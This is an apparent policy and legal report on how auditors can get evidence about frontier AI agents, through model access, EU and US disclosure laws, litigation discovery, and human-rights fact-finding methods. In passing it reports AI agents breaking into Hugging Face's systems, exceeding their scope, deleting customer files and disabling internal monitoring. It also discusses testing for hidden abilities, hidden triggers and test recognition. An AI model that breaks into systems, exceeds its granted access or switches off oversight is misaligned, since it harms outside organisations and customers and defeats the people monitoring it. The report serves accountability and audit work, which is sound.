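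Testing a helpful-only model can show what an attacker might achieve after getting around the released model's refusals. Apollo Research says it may also reveal tendencies towards deception that safety training suppressed without removing. But customers don't use the helpful-only model, so if it exceeded its scope in 1% of tasks, that would not refute a claim about the released version. The auditor should test both and report the results separately, since the difference between them suggests how much the released model's behaviour depends on its safety training.

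### Access without handing over the model

A developer can allow many of these tests without giving anyone a copy of its model, for example through the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. Sharing a few weights would probably be safe, but certain calculations that combine weights with activations could let someone reconstruct the model, so the developer would need to restrict some combinations of results. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

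Alternatively, the developer can run the auditor's tests itself. The auditor writes the test using a mock model and mock data, then sends it to the developer to run on the real ones. In the running example, the auditor could write a program that counts scope violations in the developer's logs of customer tasks. The developer would return only the total, so the auditor would never see a customer's files. The developer could also add a little random noise to the total, a technique called differential privacy, so that the total revealed almost nothing about any one customer. If there were 1,000 violations in a million tasks, the noise would change the count by only a few cases, which would not matter.

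Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust the developer to run the right program on the right data. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can reduce the need for that trust. It could certify that it ran the auditor's program on particular weights or files, without letting the auditor copy them. The developer could still leave some logs out of those files without the enclave detecting it.

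The most flexible option is to bring auditors into the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. OpenAI has since hosted several outside assessors. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block data export, logs of each session, and credentials that expire automatically. Session logs protect the developer, but they also show it what the auditor is investigating. An auditor who wants to keep some tests secret should also keep an ordinary API account.

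### The least access that each question needs

The table lists the least access that can produce useful evidence on each question, which is not always enough to settle it.

| Audit question | Least access | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent exceed its scope? | Black-box | The auditor must verify the transcript |
| How often does it do so on a defined set of tasks? | Black-box, with enough runs | Behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use |
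| Would it have exceeded its scope if a filter had not stopped it? | Black-box, with the filters off | Customers normally use the system with filters |
| How likely was it to choose a forbidden action that it did not take? | Token probabilities | They cover one step, not the whole task |
| Is it hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning | Honest models can improve too |
| Does it recognise tests without mentioning it? | Activations | Detectors may respond to something else |
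| Does it behave worse when it does not recognise a test? | The ability to edit its reasoning or alter its activations | The change may disturb other behaviour |
| Is there a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave? | Gradients, for a thorough search | Failing to find one does not prove that none exists |
| Did a flaw come from the training data? | The training data and details of the method | The auditor may need to retrain a model to be sure |
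| How often does it exceed its scope for customers? | The developer's logs, or a count the developer runs on them | The logs may be incomplete |
| What did the developer know before release? | Internal documents and staff | The developer may choose which ones the auditor sees |

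## What regulators can require developers to disclose

Auditors with only API access cannot see a developer's logs or internal documents. Some regulators can demand both, and the European Commission can also demand a model's weights. But regulators generally have to keep what they receive confidential, so outside auditors benefit mainly from the smaller set of information that developers must publish. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the other laws in the table already apply.

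| Law | Who can demand or receive information | From whom | Maximum penalty | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A summary of each model's training content, but not the answers to requests |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission, and approved researchers through a national regulator | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | The data, for approved researchers, who must publish their results |
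| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, with enforcement by the attorney general | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | A safety framework and a report on each new model, both with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A safety framework, and the office's annual report |

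### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, wherever the company is based. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the company must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It starts with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can then request the documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

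Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is examining. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors received terms like these.

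The independence rules could exclude some of the best-qualified experts. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. These agreements would not automatically disqualify them, but a developer can object to an appointment. A university group that had used only ordinary API accounts would have fewer ties for the Commission to consider.

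Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, withholding access to a model, or breaking the Act's other rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but does not say that an outsider must do it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that these developers are obliged to have external experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That commitment comes from the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model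 is about as safe as one already assessed, or they search early and find no one qualified. A developer that has not signed can try to show compliance in another way.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission also wants to know what access developers give external evaluators and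 how developers respond to the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission might therefore learn about restrictions that confidentiality agreements prevent evaluators from describing publicly.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no such exception, and a developer that does not answer can be fined.

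Virkkunen told the news agency dpa in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. On November 6 the Commission asked both companies further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

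Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Regulators cannot require a developer to disclose records of such activity if the developer never created any.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

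Any proceedings may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that, because of this exemption, the Act does not apply to the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's live systems is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data, so OpenAI could argue that it never intended to conduct such a test.

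### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, a researcher can ask a national regulator to order a very large platform or search engine to provide internal data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. The AI Act does not give researchers an equivalent right.

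This right covers an AI service only if it is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated. For example, an academic could request data about Grok's use on X. The Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

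ChatGPT is harder to classify under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI reported in 2025 that its search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. But researchers can use the DSA only after the Commission designates a service, and designating the search feature would probably not cover agents that customers build through the API. The DSA is therefore unlikely to help the auditor with 3,000 test runs.

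### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

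SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so outside auditors can treat a published risk assessment as somewhat better evidence than ordinary marketing. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Auditors can use these descriptions to decide what to request.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

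Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual third-party safety audits from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require such audits. The requirement does not guarantee independence, because a company can still choose and pay a sympathetic auditor.

California has been working on rules for the auditors themselves. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made auditors register with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and let the public report misconduct. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September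 2026 creating a state framework for independent AI auditing, but does not name them. The article also argues that large developers can absorb the cost of mandatory audits more easily than smaller rivals. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Why California required no report on the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

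- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

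OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack injured no one, and its reported damage fell far short of $1 billion, so it could be reportable only under the last category, which requires deception of the developer and a materially greater catastrophic risk. That category's exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

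The EU's Code of Practice has a broader definition that includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt. Signatories agree to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning about such a breach.

In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that deletes its own customer's files. This part of the proposal would require developers to monitor for such behaviour but not to report it.

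There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. If developers had to report every time an agent exceeded its scope, a small agency could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss an important one. But SB 53's definition is weak because it depends mostly on how much harm has already occurred, and an attack that does little damage can still show that a developer's controls have failed. A better definition might require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, with a simple form for minor cases.

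### Federal powers in the US

US federal law has no equivalent reporting duty, although it briefly had one. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce began requiring some developers to send it their safety test results before releasing a model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Biden administration based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Federal testing now relies on voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

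| Federal measure | Status | Can it compel disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies on September 29, 2026 | No, it is voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Confirmed by an official on September 30 | Yes, but the FTC normally keeps the material confidential |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Opened in September by Senator Josh Hawley | Yes, if a committee issues a subpoena |
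| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill, which lapses in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first | Not as a bill |

The Associated Press reported that the accord's signatories agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because these promises are voluntary, an outsider cannot use the accord to demand the auditor's report. Reuters reported that the FTC investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

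A congressional inquiry is the federal measure most likely to give outside auditors new evidence, because committees can publish the documents they obtain. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called for an inquiry soon after the attack, arguing that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January they will control the committees and decide which inquiries to pursue.

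The UK has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to hand over a model or documents. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts usually allow rules that make a company disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products, but they are much stricter about rules that make it express an opinion.

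California required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that these reports would make companies take positions on controversial subjects and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California later agreed not to enforce it. Keeping such reports confidential may not remove the constitutional problem, because in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also decided in 2024, the same court applied the First Amendment to risk assessments that companies would have given only to the state.

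These rulings suggest that a legislature would do better to require counts and methods than opinions. Making the hypothetical developer publish its counting rule and its numbers of test runs and violations would require only facts, while making it describe how dangerous its agent was would be closer to the rule in *X Corp.* SB 53 has elements of both, since it requires a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. California could argue that this assessment concerns the company's own product, not a political controversy.

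California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the requirement compelled speech and would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect. A state therefore has more freedom if it makes clear from the start which information it will publish.

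The federal government also opposes some state disclosure laws. An executive order from December 2025 told officials to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosure, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new laws.

### Confidentiality and public disclosure

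Confidentiality has advantages. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a model's safety filters could help attackers get around them. Confidentiality also protects any private customer files in the logs, and it may lead companies to report their mistakes more frankly. It can also make deeper access possible, because few legislatures would let a regulator demand a model's weights if it then had to publish them.

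But if everything stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator asked the right questions or understood the answers. The Commission has reason to value public scrutiny, since it learned of some incidents from the press. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. An agency that lacks specialists could get some of this checking free by publishing evidence for outside researchers to analyse.

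Redaction is often a workable compromise. In proceedings under the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version of the document and briefly describe each passage it removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that claims a violation rate could usually publish the number of runs, the types of task and the counting rule, because these would rarely help an attacker. It would have a stronger case for withholding the exact prompts, because customers could misuse them and publication would make them less useful as tests.

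### Taking the 3,000 runs to a regulator

An auditor whose 3,000 runs contradict the developer's claim could send the transcripts to the AI Office. According to Mätzler, the office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The Commission could then ask the developer for its tasks, counting rule and logs if it considered them necessary for assessing compliance, but the auditor would probably never see the reply.

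However, the developer might see the auditor's evidence. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may share them with the accused company. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read even the unredacted versions. The auditor should therefore leave out the names of confidential sources and any test tasks they plan to reuse.

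In the US, the FTC may be more useful than SB 53, because an agent that occasionally alters the wrong file does not pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual product claim before advertising it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. If the developer had advertised an error rate of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" after only 200 test runs, it could be in breach even if the figure later proved correct. The auditor can report this to the FTC but cannot make it investigate.

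## Obtaining evidence through the courts

An auditor cannot make a regulator investigate, but people can sue a developer that has harmed or misled them. In the US, a lawsuit lets them use discovery, the pretrial procedure in which each side must hand over evidence the other requests. A claimant can demand documents and data, send written questions, and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath.

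An auditor who has only tested a model usually has no claim of their own, and so no right to discovery. But the auditor can be an expert witness for someone who has a claim, such as a customer whose files an AI agent deleted. The developer's lawyers can then demand the data behind the auditor's opinion, which is another reason to log every API call. Foreign governments can sometimes seek evidence from US companies for a case outside the US, as The Gambia did with Facebook.

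### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, parties can obtain evidence if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employee suing for discrimination wanted emails that the bank had stored on backup tapes. The court used a sample to estimate the emails' likely value, then weighed the cost of restoring them against that value, the amount at stake and the parties' resources. It allowed the restoration but made the employee pay part of the cost.

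AI developers use both parts of the rule to resist requests. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about the Llama models, the court limited discovery of training data partly because the raw dataset was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how such objections can combine to create a circular requirement. The claimant needs access to show why access is necessary, but the developer doesn't have to provide any until the claimant has shown this.

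### Two cases about the same software

TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. In two criminal cases, defendants asked for its source code to challenge its reliability.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access. It reasoned that the defence's expert already understood the program's general method and could consult patents, published articles and validation studies. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access, noting that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven validation studies and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

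The defence in *Pickett* also had the example of FST, another DNA program that used the same general method as TrueAllele. Reviewers who read FST's code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation. The defendant therefore only had to show that a similar program had contained a flaw outsiders could not see, and did not have to find one in TrueAllele itself.

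The two cases came from different states, so FST may not fully explain the different results. Both were also criminal cases, with a defendant's liberty at stake, and a judge might be less generous to a company suing over a software product. Still, *Pickett* suggests that a claimant who cannot inspect one developer's agent could get out of the circle by citing documented failures in another developer's agent, especially failures that the second agent's published test results had missed.

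*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores the risk of reoffending, in sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis could see the program's inputs and outputs but not its method. The state's supreme court held that using COMPAS did not violate his right to due process, because he could check the information about him, dispute the resulting scores and consult earlier validation studies. However, it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method was secret and that no study had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

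Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue that this access was too limited. One person's inputs and score are not enough to tell whether the score reflects that person's circumstances, an average for people like them, or a mismatch between Wisconsin's population and the one used to develop the program. An auditor with an API account can learn more than Loomis could, because the auditor can change one input at a time and repeat the test thousands of times. But a court that followed *Loomis* might treat the API account as sufficient and deny access to the developer's logs.

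### Seven asymmetries

Cen, Ismael and Zheng call it "privatization of proof" when private companies, instead of courts, effectively control access to key evidence. They identify seven sources of asymmetry between the parties, and the table applies these sources to the running example.

| Source | What the developer has | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and every version | An API account for the released version |
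| Data | The training data and the tasks behind its claim | Neither |
| Documentation | Its counting rule and internal reports | Public documents |
| Logs | Records of customers' tasks | Transcripts of 3,000 test runs |
| Expertise | The staff who built the model | Their own skills and any expert they can hire |
| Compute | Enough for millions of runs | A budget for 3,000 |
| Infrastructure | Tools for searching and grading its logs | Their own test software |

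A developer that regards its source code as too sensitive to share might instead offer internal test results and supervised testing.

### A three-part test for access

Cen, Ismael and Zheng propose a test that courts could use to decide whether to grant a request:

1. **Asymmetry.** The court compares what each side has. It refuses the request if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
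2. **Justified access.** The court divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access independently. The risk is the developer's expected loss from granting the request. The court then calculates the same ratio for the minimum access needed to "reproduce the cause of action", and continues only if the requested access has at least as high a ratio.
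3. **Alternatives.** The developer can propose something less sensitive, provided that it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and does not lower the ratio. It can even accept an adverse inference, meaning that the court assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the developer.

Suppose a business bought the hypothetical agent because of the developer's claim, sues for false advertising, and hires the auditor as its expert. Six violations in 3,000 runs leave the true rate uncertain, and the developer's records could settle it, so the request for them passes the first part. The table uses invented figures for the second part.

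| Access | Cost of equivalent evidence | Developer's expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the developer's test tasks, counting rule and results | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 |
| Every customer log | $6 million | $3 million | 2 |
| A random sample of 100,000 logs, without customers' names | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 |

The business would get the sample but not the full logs. The sample should be enough, since it would contain about 100 violations if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 and about 200 if it were twice that. Under the third part, the developer could offer to run the auditor's counting program on the same logs and return only the total.

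Oddly, comparing ratios makes it easier to obtain everything when the minimum access is more dangerous. If disclosing the test tasks would cost the developer $200,000 instead of $50,000, the minimum access would have a ratio of 1, and the request for every log would pass. The third part of the test reduces this problem by letting the developer propose something safer. But the developer knows far more than the court about what its secrets are worth, so it could exaggerate the risk. The test is an academic proposal, and its main practical value may be in making both sides specify their needs and fears.

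### Starting a case with black-box results

Discovery normally begins only after a claimant gets past the pleading stage. In federal court, the complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, or the judge can dismiss the case. Black-box results can supply some of those facts. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached examples of a model reproducing its articles in response to queries. For the business suing over the agent, six verified transcripts and the developer's published figure might make the claim plausible, even though they would not prove it.

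Plaintiffs also benefit from choosing a claim that does not depend on how the model works. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program they say overruled doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth replied that the program only guided its staff. The families' contract claim went ahead because the insurer's policies had promised that physicians would make the decisions.

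In some cases the burden of proof moves between the parties. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, study how claimants with few resources can meet their share of it. Their example is Title VII, the US law against discrimination in employment, under which courts generally follow three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice affects a protected group differently. For an automated system, a statistical gap in outcomes usually serves this purpose, and an auditor can measure one through queries.
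2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant proves that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that met the same need without undue hardship.

The third step is very hard for an outsider because it seems to require training a rival model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues instead derive a formula for the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The claimant can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and extrapolate to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model has a larger gap between groups than the formula predicts for the same accuracy, a fairer alternative should exist.

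The method still requires discovery, because the employer must disclose a small sample of its training data, the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. These requests are modest compared with asking for the model itself. The researchers tested the formula only on synthetic data, and it covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant.

A buyer who sues over a false advertisement must normally prove that the advertisement was false. In accident cases, courts sometimes relax the burden of proof when direct evidence is inaccessible and the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. Doing so could help a customer whose files disappeared while only the developer's agent had access to them, but it would not establish the agent's overall violation rate.

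### What courts have ordered OpenAI to produce

The most detailed record of discovery from a frontier developer comes from the copyright cases against OpenAI, which a federal court in New York has combined. OpenAI first let the news organisations search its training data on two virtual machines. After they had spent more than 150 hours on the work, all their programs and search results on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other. The court now appears to have decided that OpenAI should search the data itself for the news organisations' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This search could miss paraphrases of the articles on other sites.

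The parties then fought over ChatGPT's output logs. According to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample first and hand over only conversations that involved the claimants' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles.

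A random sample is also more useful to an auditor than search results, because it can show how often a behaviour occurs. If a model reproduced an article in one of every million conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 cases.

OpenAI objected that complete conversations would expose private information. It contrasted the order with an earlier order involving Anthropic that covered single prompts and their outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Judge Stein found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting the use of the logs adequately protected users. Other courts do not have to follow his decision. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he was reviewing Judge Wang's rulings only for clear errors. He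 therefore did not have to decide whether he would have made the same choice.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from before and after a filter would help an auditor separate the model's behaviour from the filter's effect. In May, OpenAI also had to hand over three executives' testimony from Elon Musk's separate lawsuit, as Weld (2026) reports in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*. The journal and testimony could help show what the company knew.

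### Protective orders and neutral experts

Most of this evidence will not reach outside auditors. Courts commonly issue protective orders, which limit who can see material from discovery and what they can do with it. The claimant's lawyers and approved experts may read a developer's logs but cannot publish them. The public learns mainly from trials and court filings, which may be redacted.

A court can also appoint a neutral expert to examine evidence that neither side wants the other to control. In the running example, this expert could run the auditor's counting program on the developer's logs, check that no logs were missing, and report the total to both sides. It could be hard to find an expert who has no ties to a developer and has the technical skill to notice a misleading selection of logs.

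### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct.

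OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. California also claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI knowingly lacked adequate safeguards and that it misled the public. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* says no court has tested any of the allegations. Attorney General Bonta's office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but so far the public has only the state's account of it. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

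An attorney general can demand documents before suing, which partly avoids the problem of needing evidence to sue and needing to sue to get evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of September. The complaint says that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June, claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and pleaded everything else "upon information and belief".

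Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said discovery in the California case could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

### When evidence is lost

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or tell a jury to do so, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it, not if the party was merely careless. Human rights bodies also draw adverse inferences, under different rules.

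In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations, kept deleting logs after a court ordered it to preserve them, and falsely claimed that it could not search its data efficiently. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that the full logs would have shown systematic copying. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*) and told the court that it had not violated the order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The public version of the motion redacts the key testimony, so outsiders cannot judge which side is right.

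An adverse inference can decide a legal dispute, but even if the court drew one, auditors could not use it to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

Rule 37(e) also does little about records that never existed. The California complaint notes that OpenAI's agents were able to disable monitoring inside the company. If an agent switched off logging before it misbehaved, the developer would have no log to preserve, and it would be hard to argue that the developer intended the loss.

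The duty to preserve evidence starts once a party should expect a lawsuit. If a developer routinely deletes task logs after 30 days, a customer who waits a year to complain may find nothing left and have no remedy under this rule. The customer should therefore write to the developer immediately, describe the likely claim and ask it to keep the relevant logs. Fifteen states have made a similar demand of OpenAI over its Hugging Face records.

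## How human rights investigators establish facts without access

UN human rights inquiries cannot order a government to hand over documents or admit investigators, and the governments they investigate often refuse to do either. Investigators still reach findings from witnesses, satellite images, videos and public statements that the government does not control. An uninvited auditor of an AI model has a similar problem, because they have API transcripts but none of the developer's records.

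The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) had supported or deployed nearly 50 inquiries by 2014. Its guide to running them, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), is about violations by states and armed groups, not AI, so any parallel with an AI audit is an analogy that OHCHR does not draw.

### How a UN inquiry proceeds

An inquiry starts from a mandate, often issued by the UN Human Rights Council, the Security Council or the Secretary-General. Some mandates are narrow, such as that of a 2004 commission on Côte d'Ivoire, which had to investigate violations connected with a single planned march. More often the mandate is broad, so the inquiry's members first decide which places, period, violations and actors it covers.

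They then write an investigation plan setting out what they already know, what they still need and who might have it. They rarely have time to investigate every incident, so they choose by criteria such as seriousness, region, how well an incident illustrates a pattern, and how easily they can get information about it.

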